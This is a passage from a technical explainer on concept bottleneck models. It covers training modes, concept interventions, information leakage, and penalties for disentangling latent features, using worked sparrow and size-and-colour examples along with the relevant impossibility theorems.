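Here *L*<sub>Y</sub> is the error in the species prediction, *c*<sub>ij</sub> is the human label for concept *j* in photograph *i*, and *L*<sub>Cj</sub> measures the gap between that label and the unit's value. The smaller λ is, the further training can move the concept values from the labels to improve the species prediction. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the x-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds because these values gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high.

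At λ = 0 the concept term disappears, so the units can represent anything and the model is a standard one with a narrow layer. As λ grows without limit, even a tiny rise in concept loss outweighs any improvement in species prediction. The encoder therefore minimises only the concept loss, and the label predictor is limited to the values the encoder outputs. Sequential training does this in two steps. It trains *g* on the concept labels and freezes it, then trains *f* on *g*'s outputs.

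Independent training corresponds to no value of λ. It trains *f* on the human labels, so *f* receives the encoder's output only after both parts are trained. If the encoder is often wrong about beak length, *f* learns under sequential training to give the beak value less weight, while an independently trained *f* weights it as if it were always correct. The independent model should therefore do worse on its own but better when a person supplies every true value, and Koh and colleagues found this pattern on the x-rays.

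### Correcting a concept by hand

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, illustrate an intervention with a bird whose striped chest the encoder misses. Suppose that *f* separates two sparrow species with the score

$$s = 4\times\text{striped chest}-3\times\text{warm-coloured eyebrow}$$

and answers "Savannah sparrow" if *s* is positive and "Le Conte's sparrow" if it is negative. The encoder gives 0.1 for the chest and 0.6 for the eyebrow, so *s* = 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 and the answer is Le Conte's. A user who can see the stripes replaces 0.1 with 1. Now *s* = 4 − 1.8 = 2.2, and the answer changes to Savannah. Only *f* runs again, and the eyebrow value stays at 0.6.

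The intervention changes a number inside the network and does not show what causes what in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling in a knee may not cause arthritis, but if the two are correlated, correcting the swelling value can still improve the predicted grade.

In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, *f* receives log-odds rather than probabilities. Certainty corresponds to infinite log-odds, so a user can't enter 1 to mark a concept as present. Koh and colleagues instead set the concept's unit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept is present and to the 5th if it is absent. They suspected that this makeshift rule partly explains why interventions helped these models less than the independent one.

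### Concepts as a side task

Many networks use concept labels without a bottleneck. In a multitask network, one hidden layer feeds separate outputs for the concepts and the species. The training loss can be the same weighted sum as before. But if a user changes the stripe output from 0.1 to 1, the species prediction stays the same, because the stripe output doesn't feed into the species output. The two outputs may also depend on different hidden units, in which case a correct "striped chest" prediction doesn't help explain the species prediction.

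A milder version of this problem arises when a bottleneck model also has a direct path from the photograph to the label predictor. Correcting the stripe unit changes the species score, but the direct path may still carry the network's original evidence about stripes, so the correction may be only partial.

A developer can also work with directions in a hidden layer instead of single units. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes how to find a concept activation vector. The developer passes examples with and without stripes through the network, records the activations *h* of one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The vector *v* perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the stripe direction. The labelled set can be small and separate from the bird data.

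Lee and colleagues present this as a way to analyse finished networks. A developer could turn it into a training penalty by adding, for each labelled example, a term such as

$$\log\big(1+e^{-t\,\langle v,\,h(x)\rangle}\big)$$

where *t* is 1 for striped examples and −1 for plain ones. The term shrinks as striped examples move along *v* and plain ones move the opposite way. The species prediction depends on *h*, so pushing *h* along *v* can change the answer, which editing a side output cannot. But this penalty guarantees less than a bottleneck does. It makes *v* separate the labelled examples, while other directions remain free to carry information about stripes as well. Concept whitening, a related method that aligns whole axes with concepts, belongs with the disentanglement penalties.

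### Two striped birds

Even in a concept bottleneck, the concept values can carry information that their labels don't describe. Suppose two equally common bird species both have striped chests, and "striped chest" is the only concept unit. Photographs of species A get a value of 0.95 and photographs of species B get 0.60. Both count as striped at the usual cut-off of 0.5, so concept accuracy is perfect. But the final layer can compute 20 × (value − 0.775), which is 3.5 for A and −3.5 for B, and identify each species with 97% confidence. A reader who sees "striped" for both birds can't tell why the answers differ. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives a similar example in which a network separates cats from dogs by whether "fur" or "tail" has the slightly higher probability.

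Joint training rewards this behaviour. If both birds had a value of 0.95, the final layer could do no better than chance, and the average task loss would be 0.693 and the average concept loss 0.051. With values of 0.95 and 0.60, the task loss falls to 0.030 and the concept loss rises to 0.281. The total loss is lower whenever λ is below about 2.9, and Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for birds. Raising λ shrinks the gap between the two values but does not close it. Values of 0.95 and 0.94 add only 0.005 to the average concept loss, and a final layer with a weight of 700 instead of 20 separates them equally well. At that gap, the distortion lowers the total loss for any λ up to about 125.

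An intervention can now cause an error. If a user confirms that bird B is striped by setting the value for stripes to 1, the score becomes 20 × 0.225 = 4.5, and the network switches from the right species to the wrong one.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives formal definitions using mutual information, written *I*(*A*; *B*), which is the number of bits by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. Task leakage occurs when a unit tells more about the species than its true concept does:

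$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

In the example, both species are striped, so the true concept provides 0 bits, while the unit provides 1 bit. Leakage between concepts occurs when the stripe unit contains more information about another concept, such as beak length, than the stripe labels do.

### Why separate training does not prevent leakage

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage occurs in sequential training as well as joint training. Early work attributed it to joint training because the species loss affects the encoder only in that setup, while an encoder trained on concept labels alone is not rewarded for encoding the species. In one of the paper's tests, which used handwritten digits without any fours or fives, a second network could still tell odd from even with 69% accuracy from the probabilities for "is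 a four" and "is a five".

A concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between having the concept and lacking it, so it can also carry information about other properties that vary with that distance. If species B has fainter stripes than species A, an encoder trained only on concept labels, without the species loss, will produce values like 0.95 for A and 0.60 for B. A label predictor trained afterwards on those values can learn to use the difference.

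Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding unlabelled units to hold information the concept list left out. This failed because nothing in the loss forces that information into the unlabelled units rather than the labelled ones. Removing correlations between units also failed, because uncorrelated units can still depend on each other.

Rounding each concept to yes or no removes the most obvious way to pass extra information through the concepts. Havasi and colleagues call such models hard and those that pass on probabilities soft. In a hard model, *f* learns from true yes-or-no labels. For a new photograph, the model repeatedly draws yes or no for each concept according to its probability and averages the resulting predictions. It can then no longer tell the two striped species apart. Even so, Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising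 amount of information about simple images, because with enough concepts the pattern of answers acts as a code.

Hard models also tend to be less accurate, for which Havasi and colleagues gave two reasons. One is that ordinary encoders predict each concept separately and can't express that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other. Their remedy was to predict the concepts one after another, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account. The other reason is an incomplete concept list. To measure it, they defined a completeness score

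$$\mathcal C=\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

which is the share of the available information about the answer that the concepts contain. With four equally common species, two striped and two plain, the species amounts to 2 bits and the stripes provide 1. If the photographs identify every species, the score is 0.5.

When the score is low, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no features. Unlike leakage, this channel is explicit, and the user can turn it off. When it is off, the model replaces the unnamed features with an estimate based on the named concepts, so the prediction depends only on those concepts.

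### A limit on what a unit can hold

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traced leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't prevent the unit from encoding other information. Because a real number has unlimited decimal places, a single unit could, in the worst case, encode an entire photograph and still satisfy the loss.

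They therefore added the missing requirement. Once the concept *c* is known, the unit's value *z* should reveal nothing more about the photograph *x*, which means that *I*(*Z*; *X* | *C*) should be zero. This quantity equals

$$\mathbb E_{x,c}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z\mid c)\big)\Big]$$

where *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. The first distribution describes the unit's value for one photograph, and the second describes its value across all photographs with the same concept label.

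The second distribution is hard to compute during training because it depends on the whole data set. Almudévar and colleagues replaced it with a simple distribution *q*(*z* | *c*) that predicts the unit from the concept. The substitution gives

$$I(Z;X\mid C)=\mathbb E\big[D_{KL}(p(z\mid x)\Vert q(z\mid c))\big]-\mathbb E\big[D_{KL}(p(z\mid c)\Vert q(z\mid c))\big]$$

The subtracted term can't be negative, so the remaining term is an upper bound, and lowering it limits the extra information. They then assumed that both distributions in this bound are normal with variance 1. The encoder supplies the mean *g*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) and adds random noise, while *q* is centred on a fixed target *t*(*c*<sub>j</sub>), which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The divergence between them is half the squared distance between their means, so the whole derivation ends in a simple penalty:

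$$\gamma\sum_j\big(g_j(x)-t(c_j)\big)^2$$

This joins the task and concept losses, with its own strength γ.

Suppose the stripe unit holds log-odds. The values 0.95 and 0.60 become 2.94 and 0.41, and their squared distances from 3 are 0.003 and 6.7. The penalty falls almost entirely on bird B and pulls its value towards bird A's. Without the noise, a final layer with a large enough weight could separate the species using any gap, however small. The noise limits the layer's accuracy to about 54% for values of 0.95 and 0.94, whatever its weight. Interventions also become simpler, because the user sets the unit to 3 or −3, the training targets, and no longer needs percentiles.

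The penalty lowers accuracy whenever the concept list is incomplete. On one artificial data set whose concepts gave little information about the answer, task accuracy fell from 100% to about 25% at the strongest setting. Almudévar and colleagues did not consider such losses a fault, because the lost accuracy came from information outside the concepts. The developer also has to choose γ but cannot measure leakage of factors that nobody labelled. The researchers suggested guiding this choice with scores that compare the units with the known concept labels.

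Even a strong penalty leaves some leakage if photographs are ambiguous, because the value that minimises the average squared distance is the average target. With targets of 3 for stripes and −3 for no stripes, that average is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7 for a photograph with a 95% chance of showing stripes, and 0.6 for one with a 60% chance. The penalty therefore discourages differences that training creates to help predict the species, but leaves those that reflect real uncertainty, which Mahinpei and colleagues had identified in sequential training.

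### The case for leakage

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes leakage as the most fundamental drawback of supervised concept learning. Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees. A model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" must get the missing information elsewhere or make more errors. Concept lists are usually incomplete because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every useful property. When the list is incomplete, banning leakage limits accuracy to what the listed concepts allow. With only 22 bird concepts, a bottleneck with little leakage reached 48% accuracy, while a model with 500 additional free units reached 73%.

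He calls leakage benign if it satisfies two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation consists of a part that interventions change, *C̄*<sub>i</sub>, and a remainder, *R*<sub>i</sub>. The conditions are

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

where the subscript −*i* means all concepts except *i*. The condition on the left, sufficiency, says that the remainders contain everything about the answer that the concepts miss. The one on the right, localization, says that what a concept contributes to the answer sits in the part that a user can change.

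To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss to training, which is the task loss after every concept has its true value:

$$\mathcal L_{int}=\mathbb E\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

He proved that, under idealised assumptions, minimising this loss is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. For localization he offered only a hypothesis, that networks tend towards simple solutions and that using the corrected values is simpler than encoding the same concepts again elsewhere. The loss works only if the network can store the extra information outside the corrected values. In the example of the two striped birds, correcting both values to 1 erases the difference between them, and training cannot restore it. Free units can preserve this difference because they keep their values during an intervention.

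His defence of interpretability is less convincing. He argues that no one can test whether leakage makes a model less interpretable until someone defines "interpretable", and that leaky models do well on the usual measures. For each species, he compared the five largest final-layer weights in the model with 500 free units with those in the model with little leakage. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two models with little leakage trained from different random starting values. But the largest weights don't show how much the 500 free units together contribute to the score, and the additional 25 points of accuracy depend on information outside the 22 concepts.

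Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a testable definition, in which people predict a model's output from its explanation. This test would distinguish the two kinds of model. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts leaves any concept model's predictions partly unexplained. Such a list does leave the correct species partly unexplained, but if a model's final layer receives only yes-or-no concepts, its output follows entirely from those concepts, even when it is wrong. Leakage removes this property but improves accuracy.

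His conditions don't make interventions safe either, as he acknowledged in part by noting that safety also depends on the label predictor. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, proves that correcting the concepts can raise the squared error by an arbitrarily large amount, even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

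The harm arises because a correction changes the concept value but not the free units. Suppose a free unit is 1 when the bird is species A and the stripe value is 1, or when the bird is species B and the stripe value is 0, and is 0 otherwise. The final layer can always recover the species from the two values together. If the encoder misses the stripes on a bird of species A, both values are 0, and the final layer still predicts A. When a user corrects the stripe value to 1, the free unit stays at 0, and the final layer predicts B.

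Users rarely check every concept, so Verghese and colleagues also looked at partial corrections, which the intervention loss ignores. They added a penalty on any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

$$\mathcal L_{mono}=\mathbb E\big[\max(\ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S,\;0)\big]$$

Here ℓ<sub>S</sub> is the task loss after a user has corrected the concepts in the set *S*, and *i* is the next concept to correct. The number of such sets doubles with each added concept, so training samples them at random. Training also blocks this penalty from changing the concept values, since the encoder could otherwise lower the penalty by predicting concepts less faithfully. On the bird data, the share of correction sequences that at some point did worse than no correction fell from 91% with the intervention loss alone to 51% when this penalty was added. Correcting concepts is thus safer after such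 training, but it can still make predictions worse.

### What labels cost and what they replace

Labelling the bird photographs took almost 3.7 million yes-or-no answers. Training the encoder and the label predictor separately can reduce this work a little, because they can learn from different examples. Bogani and colleagues trained the encoder of their six-concept model on 28,470 concept values, equivalent to 4,745 fully labelled photographs, but needed only 51 photographs of the two sparrow species to train the label predictor.

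Concept labels can also reduce the number of training examples a model needs. Koh and colleagues analysed a linear case in which the answer depends on *d* inputs only through *k* concepts. They compared the excess error of independent training, meaning its error above the best achievable, with that of a standard model. For very large training sets,

$$\frac{\text{excess error with concepts}}{\text{excess error without}}\le 1-\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_C^2}$$

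where σ<sub>Y</sub>² and σ<sub>C</sub>² are the amounts of noise in the answer and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and noise of 1 and 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.1. If the concept noise rises to 10, the bound is 0.91 and the labels may bring hardly any benefit. The result also assumes a complete list. In medicine the trade may still be attractive, because a doctor who already has to examine an x-ray can add a few labels at little extra cost, while recruiting another patient is expensive.

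### Labels from other models

Lee and colleagues describe several systems that avoid human labelling. The systems take candidate concepts from ConceptNet (a database of everyday knowledge), a list of 20,000 common English words, or the language model GPT-3. They then use CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases as vectors in the same space. An image gets a higher value for the concept "striped chest" the closer its vector is to that phrase's vector.

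With such labels, concept accuracy measures agreement with another network. If CLIP associates "striped chest" with woodland, a penalty that rewards agreement with CLIP will teach the encoder the same association without lowering its accuracy score. The similarities are also continuous, so they allow the same leakage as human-labelled probabilities. Models newer than GPT-3 (2020) and CLIP (2021) should make fewer mistakes, but even perfect labels don't limit what other information a unit can encode.

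A longer list of concepts does not guarantee completeness either. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that models with machine-made concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their lists are incomplete. The approach also requires concepts that can be put into words and a labelling model with knowledge of the field, so it may not work for specialised tasks.

Many of these systems don't reshape the network. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) note in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* that such systems convert a finished network by relating its activations to a list of concepts and training a new classifier on top. This assumes the network already encodes the listed concepts. If it never learned the concept "striped chest", the conversion still produces a number with that label.

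Schrodi and colleagues dropped the list. They arranged a finished network's activations in a matrix *A*, with one row per image, and looked for two matrices without negative entries whose product approximates it:

$$\min_{U\ge0,\;C\ge0}\;\lVert A-UC^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

Each column of *C* is a discovered concept, and the corresponding entries of *U* give its strength in each image. A new classifier then predicts the answer from these concepts, with sparsity penalties on its weights and on the number of concepts active in each image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the classifier used an average of 21 of the 3,000 concepts per image. The concepts come without names. Concept 1985 responded to the blade of a chainsaw. The researchers checked this by removing the blade from a picture, and the response dropped.

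## Penalties for overlapping latent features and what they guarantee

A developer who has no concept labels can still discourage latent features from overlapping. Suppose a network processes drawings of one shape that vary only in size and in colour, from red to blue. In a readable network, one feature would follow size and another colour. Without labels, the developer can't train for this directly, so the penalty has to measure overlap in some other way. Researchers often call features that don't overlap "orthogonal", but they use the word for four different properties, and a network can have one without the others.

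### Four meanings of "orthogonal"

Two features are uncorrelated when their covariance over the data set is zero. The matching penalty adds up the squared covariances of all pairs:

$$\Omega=\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j)^2$$

Locatello and colleagues compared several methods that learn features without labels. One of them, DIP-VAE-I, uses this covariance penalty and also pushes each feature's variance towards 1, because otherwise a network could lower the covariances by shrinking every feature.

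Statistical independence is stricter than zero covariance because it requires that the value of one feature give no information about the other. If *z*₁ follows a standard normal distribution and *z*₂ = *z*₁², their covariance is zero because positive and negative values cancel, but *z*₁ still determines *z*₂.

Penalties for dependence usually act on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns by compressing images and reconstructing them. For each image *x*, an encoder outputs a mean and a spread for every feature. The network draws a random code *z* from the resulting normal distribution *q*(*z* | *x*), and a decoder reconstructs the image from this code. The β-VAE, a widely used version, maximises

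$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\mathbb E_{q(z\mid x)}\log p(x\mid z)-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

The left term rewards accurate reconstruction. The right term pulls the codes towards a fixed distribution *p*(*z*), normally one in which all features are independent standard normal variables. An ordinary variational autoencoder has β = 1, and the β-VAE uses a larger value. Averaged over images, the divergence in the right term splits into two parts:

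$$I(x;z)+D_{KL}\big(q(z)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

Here *q*(*z*) is the distribution of codes over the whole data set. Lowering the second part pushes the features towards independence. Lowering *I*(*x*; *z*) removes information about the image, so a large β also makes reconstructions worse. The later methods FactorVAE and β-TCVAE keep β at 1 and add a penalty on the total correlation, which measures only how far the features are from being independent.

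Most of these penalties apply to the randomly sampled codes, but people usually examine the means. Suppose the means of two features each have variance 0.1 and their covariance is 0.09, and the encoder adds independent noise of variance 0.9 to each. The correlation is then 0.09 between the codes but 0.9 between the means. Locatello and colleagues found this pattern in trained models, except with DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the covariance of the means.

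"Orthogonal" can also describe directions in a hidden layer. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, worked with concept activation vectors, the directions that represent labelled concepts in a finished network. They put the vectors, scaled to length 1, in the rows of a matrix *C* and penalised

$$\lVert CC^{\top}-I\rVert_F^2=\sum_{i\neq j}\cos^2(c_i,c_j)$$

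Erogullari and colleagues adjust only the vectors and leave the network unchanged, but they suggest adding the term to the network's training.

Perpendicular directions can have strongly correlated activations. For example, two hidden units whose activations are always equal have a correlation of 1, even though their axes are perpendicular. For directions *v* and *w* of length 1, the covariance of the activations along them is *v*<sup>⊤</sup>Σ*w*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer. Whitening makes Σ the identity matrix, so this covariance equals the cosine between *v* and *w*, and perpendicular directions are also uncorrelated.

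Finally, two units might read different inputs. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TANGOS*, designed a penalty for this on tables of data. Let *a*<sup>i</sup>(*x*) be the gradient of hidden unit *i* with respect to the input features. For *d* hidden units, the penalty on one example is

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{d}\sum_{i}\lVert a^i(x)\rVert_1+\frac{2\lambda_2}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|\langle a^i(x),a^j(x)\rangle|}{\lVert a^i(x)\rVert_2\,\lVert a^j(x)\rVert_2}$$

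The λ₁ term encourages each unit to depend on few inputs, and the λ₂ term penalises the average absolute cosine between the attributions of two units. In a table with columns for age, weight and height, units with attributions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) share the age column and have a cosine of 0.6. Units can share inputs even when their cosine is zero, as with (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), which both use age and weight. The λ₁ term discourages this pattern, because spreading an attribution of fixed length over two columns raises its L1 norm.

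Jeffares and colleagues aimed to make networks more accurate rather than more readable. They treated the units in the last hidden layer as an ensemble, a group of predictors whose weighted average is the output. When the weights add up to 1, the output's squared error equals the units' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the output. Suppose the true value is 9 and two equally weighted units predict 8 and 12. Their average squared error is 5 and their average squared distance from the output of 10 is 4, so the output's squared error is 1. Units that read different inputs should disagree more, which lowers the output's error if the units stay as accurate as before.

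### Why separation does not pick out size and colour

Suppose that size *s* and colour *c* are independent standard normal variables, and consider two other features:

$$a=\frac{s+c}{\sqrt2},\qquad b=\frac{c-s}{\sqrt2}$$

Both *a* and *b* have variance 1. Their covariance is half the variance of colour minus half the variance of size, which is 0. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so *a* and *b* are independent standard normal variables, just like *s* and *c*. But each mixes size with colour. *a* and *b* are the size and colour axes rotated by 45 degrees, and any other angle would also give independent standard normal variables.

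The table gives each penalty's value for both pairs of features in the simplest case, where the network's two inputs are size and colour themselves.

| Property | Quantity penalised | Size and colour | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | squared covariance | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | total correlation | 0 | 0 |
| Perpendicular | squared cosine between directions | 0 | 0 |
| Reading different inputs | cosine between attributions | 0 | 0 |
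| Reading few inputs | L1 norm of each unit's attribution | 1 | 1.41 |

Only the L1 term from TANGOS distinguishes the two pairs, and it can only because each input is already a readable factor. In a drawing, size and colour affect many of the same pixels, so making each latent feature depend on fewer pixels would not separate them.

### The impossibility theorem

The example depends on a special property of the normal distribution, since independent standard normal variables look the same from every angle. Locatello and colleagues proved that the problem is general. Take any *d* > 1 independent factors *z* with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions *f* such that *f*(*z*) has exactly the same distribution as *z*, while almost everywhere

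$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\neq 0\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

Every new factor therefore changes whenever any one of the old factors does.

In the proof, *f* first replaces each factor by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and then converts the percentiles to standard normal scores. It rotates these scores and converts the results back to percentiles and then to the original scales. This restores the original distribution because the rotated scores are still independent standard normal variables. Only the rotation mixes the variables, since every other step acts on one variable at a time. The rotation matrix is chosen to have no zero entries, so every output depends on every input.

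For example, if size and colour are uniform between 0 and 1, a shape with size 0.9 and colour 0.5 has normal scores of 1.28 and 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and −0.91, and converting back to the uniform scale gives 0.82 and 0.18. Changing only the size, from 0.9 to 0.5, changes both new values to 0.5.

Suppose one process generates drawings from *z*. Another could start from *f*(*z*), undo *f* and draw the same shapes. The two processes produce identical collections of drawings, so a method trained only on the drawings learns the same features in both cases. If those features match the factors of one process, they mix the factors of the other.

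Even unlimited drawings leave the two processes indistinguishable. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with some methods that learn from labels, which approach the right answer as their data set grows.

Penalising dependence does exclude some mixtures. If a network outputs the sum and difference of two uniform factors, the difference must be near zero when the sum is near its maximum, so the two outputs are dependent. Independent component analysis, a classical method for separating mixed signals, uses this kind of dependence to recover independent factors from linear mixtures when the factors are not normally distributed. The penalty does not exclude the function *f*, because *f* mixes the factors non-linearly in a way that makes the outputs independent. Neural networks are flexible enough to learn such functions.

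The theorem covers arbitrary data and learning methods, and particular ones may do better. Real images may have structure that singles out one set of factors, and a training method may favour that set. In a β-VAE, for example, the encoder adds independent noise to each feature. If the amounts of noise differ, rotating the axes would make the noise correlated, which the encoder can't represent, so the objective may favour some axes. But nothing in the drawings guarantees that those axes are size and colour. In their large experiment, Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

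### Labels that fix the rotation

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduces a method that replaces batch normalisation, a common step that centres and rescales each unit's activations, at one layer of an image network. The method uses a small set of labelled examples to determine how to rotate the axes of that layer's latent space.

The whitening step subtracts the average activation μ from the layer's activations *Z*, which have one column per image, and multiplies the result by a matrix *W*:

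$$\psi(Z)=W(Z-\mu\mathbf 1^{\top}),\qquad W^{\top}W=\Sigma^{-1}$$

The new features have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. This condition doesn't determine *W* completely, because *Q*<sup>⊤</sup>*W* also satisfies it for any rotation matrix *Q*. The same freedom allowed size and colour to be replaced by their sum and difference.

The alignment step uses this freedom. For each of *k* concepts, the developer collects *n*<sub>j</sub> example images with activations *Z*<sub>cj</sub>. These images can come from a separate data set, so the images for the main task need no concept labels. The method then looks for the axes *q*<sub>j</sub>, the columns of *Q*, on which the examples of each concept have the highest average value:

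$$\max_{q_1,\dots,q_k}\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n_j}\,q_j^{\top}\,\psi(Z_{c_j})\,\mathbf 1\qquad\text{subject to}\quad Q^{\top}Q=I$$

Suppose a layer has two whitened features, on which large shapes average (0.6, −0.6) and blue shapes average (0.6, 0.6). The best axes are (0.71, −0.71) for size and (0.71, 0.71) for colour. On these axes, large shapes average 0.85 for size and 0 for colour.

Training alternates between the two goals. For 20 batches, the network learns its main task with the axes held fixed. Then, with all other parameters fixed, a small update turns the axes towards the concept examples, using a formula that keeps *Q* an exact rotation. Decorrelation is a constraint built into the layer, so it has no strength λ to tune. But the concept examples only turn the axes and never directly train the layers below, so if those layers don't distinguish the concept, no rotation will produce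 a feature that does.

The labels also fix only the axes assigned to the labeled concepts. In a layer with 512 units and 7 concepts, the other 505 axes can rotate among themselves without affecting the objective, so each may mix any number of factors. They can also carry information about the labeled concepts, even though they are uncorrelated with the labeled axes.

### Sparse activations

Sparsity can determine the axes without labels. Suppose each drawing activates only one factor, so that a typical code is (1, 0), with an L1 norm of 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the code to (0.71, −0.71), which has the same Euclidean length but an L1 norm of 1.41. An L1 penalty on the activations therefore favours the original axes.

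This works only if the factors are sparse. If a typical code is (1, 1), its L1 norm is 2, and the same rotation produces (1.41, 0) with a norm of 1.41, so the penalty is now lower for the mixture. When size and colour are independent standard normal variables, the average L1 norm is about 1.60 at every angle, so the average penalty does not depend on the rotation. Sparsity suits this example poorly because every shape has some size and some colour. It works better for factors that most images lack, such as the presence of an aeroplane or a dog.

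### Conditions under which training finds the factors

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, worked out conditions under which training an ordinary classifier recovers the factors behind its data. They assume that *n* factors *z* generate each input through a continuous and invertible function, and that the probability of each class depends on the factors through a matrix *W*\*:

$$p(y\mid z)=\mathrm{softmax}(W^{*}z)$$

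The network converts each input into *m* hidden activations *h*. A final layer *U* uses them to compute one score per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The rank of *W*\*, written *n*′, is the number of independent combinations of factors that affect the class. The theorems describe the lowest possible loss on unlimited data, which real training may not reach.

If *m* is at least *n*′, every network with the lowest loss satisfies

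$$h(z)=Az+\nu(z),\qquad UA=W^{*}$$

where ν(*z*) is a remainder that the final layer ignores. The argument is short. A network with enough units can match the true class probabilities exactly. The logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is linear in the factors, so the part of *h* that affects the classes must be linear too. Class labels thus rule out the bent mixtures in the impossibility theorem, but *A* can still be any suitable linear mixture, including the sum and difference of size and colour. If *m* is smaller than *n*′, the best network is generally non-linear in the factors, and even this partial recovery fails.

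Zhou and Klindt proved that training recovers individual factors under a longer list of conditions:

- The process first chooses a class, with all classes equally common, and then draws the factors independently from exponential distributions, which allow no negative values and make small ones most common.
- The entropy of these distributions, a measure of how spread out they are, is the same for every class.
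- The numbers of units, factors and relevant combinations are all equal.
- Activations are never negative, and their total variance within classes has a fixed value.
- Among the networks with the lowest loss, training selects the one with the smallest average squared activation.

Each unit then equals one factor multiplied by a positive number. To see why, take a unit that computes *αz*₁ + *βz*₂, where both factors have mean 1 within a class. An exponential variable with mean 1 also has variance 1, so the unit's variance is α² + β². Suppose this equals 1. The average squared activation is the variance plus the squared mean:

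$$(\alpha^2+\beta^2)+(\alpha+\beta)^2=2+2\alpha\beta$$

The value is 2 for a unit that reads one factor and 3 for a unit that mixes both equally. Neither weight can be negative because the unit's activation can't be, so the minimum requires one weight to be zero. The squared penalty doesn't produce sparsity by itself. It works here because the factors and activations are non-negative and the fixed variance prevents the network from shrinking its activations.

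Another theorem reverses the order, so the factors determine the class probabilities. It allows more factors than units if at most *k* factors are non-zero at a time. The class depends on a compressed version *A*\**z* of the factors, and no non-zero vector *v* with at most 2*k* non-zero entries may satisfy *A*\**v* = 0. Two values of *z* that each have at most *k* non-zero entries differ in at most 2*k* entries, so this condition ensures that they remain different after compression. As before, *m* must be at least *n*′. The network's matrix *A* then maps exactly the same vectors to zero as *A*\* does. In addition, *z* is the only vector with at most *k* non-zero entries that satisfies *Az* = *h̃*(*z*), where *h̃* is the part of the activations that the final layer uses.

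For example, two units can represent three factors along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). If only one factor can be active, the activations (0.71, 0.71) must come from the third factor. If two can be active, they could also come from the first two together.

Zhou and Klindt present this as an explanation for why sparse autoencoders succeed. But the theorem recovers the factors only for someone who already knows *A*, and a sparse autoencoder has to find *A* from the activations alone. The individual units also remain mixtures, so a reader needs the decoding step to learn anything from them.

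The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions rarely hold exactly in real data, and they consider the largest gap to be the assumption that a true sparse process generated the data. Normally distributed size and colour would satisfy neither set of extra conditions. In simulations, single units still aligned with single factors under moderate violations of several conditions, but this alignment degraded sharply when factors could be negative.

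### Sparse predictors for many tasks

Even if every drawing has a size and a colour, a task may need only one of them. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) used this kind of sparsity in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*. They call learned features disentangled if they equal the true factors up to reordering and rescaling, and linearly entangled if they are some other invertible linear mixture of those factors.

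If a developer fits a linear predictor without a penalty, entanglement makes no difference to its predictions. For a task that depends on size alone, the weights on size and colour are (1, 0). On the features *a* and *b*, the weights are (0.71, −0.71), which give the same result because size equals (*a* − *b*)/√2. In general, for features *Lf*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) are the true factors and *L* is an invertible matrix, the best weights with unlimited data are

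$$\hat W=WL^{-1}$$

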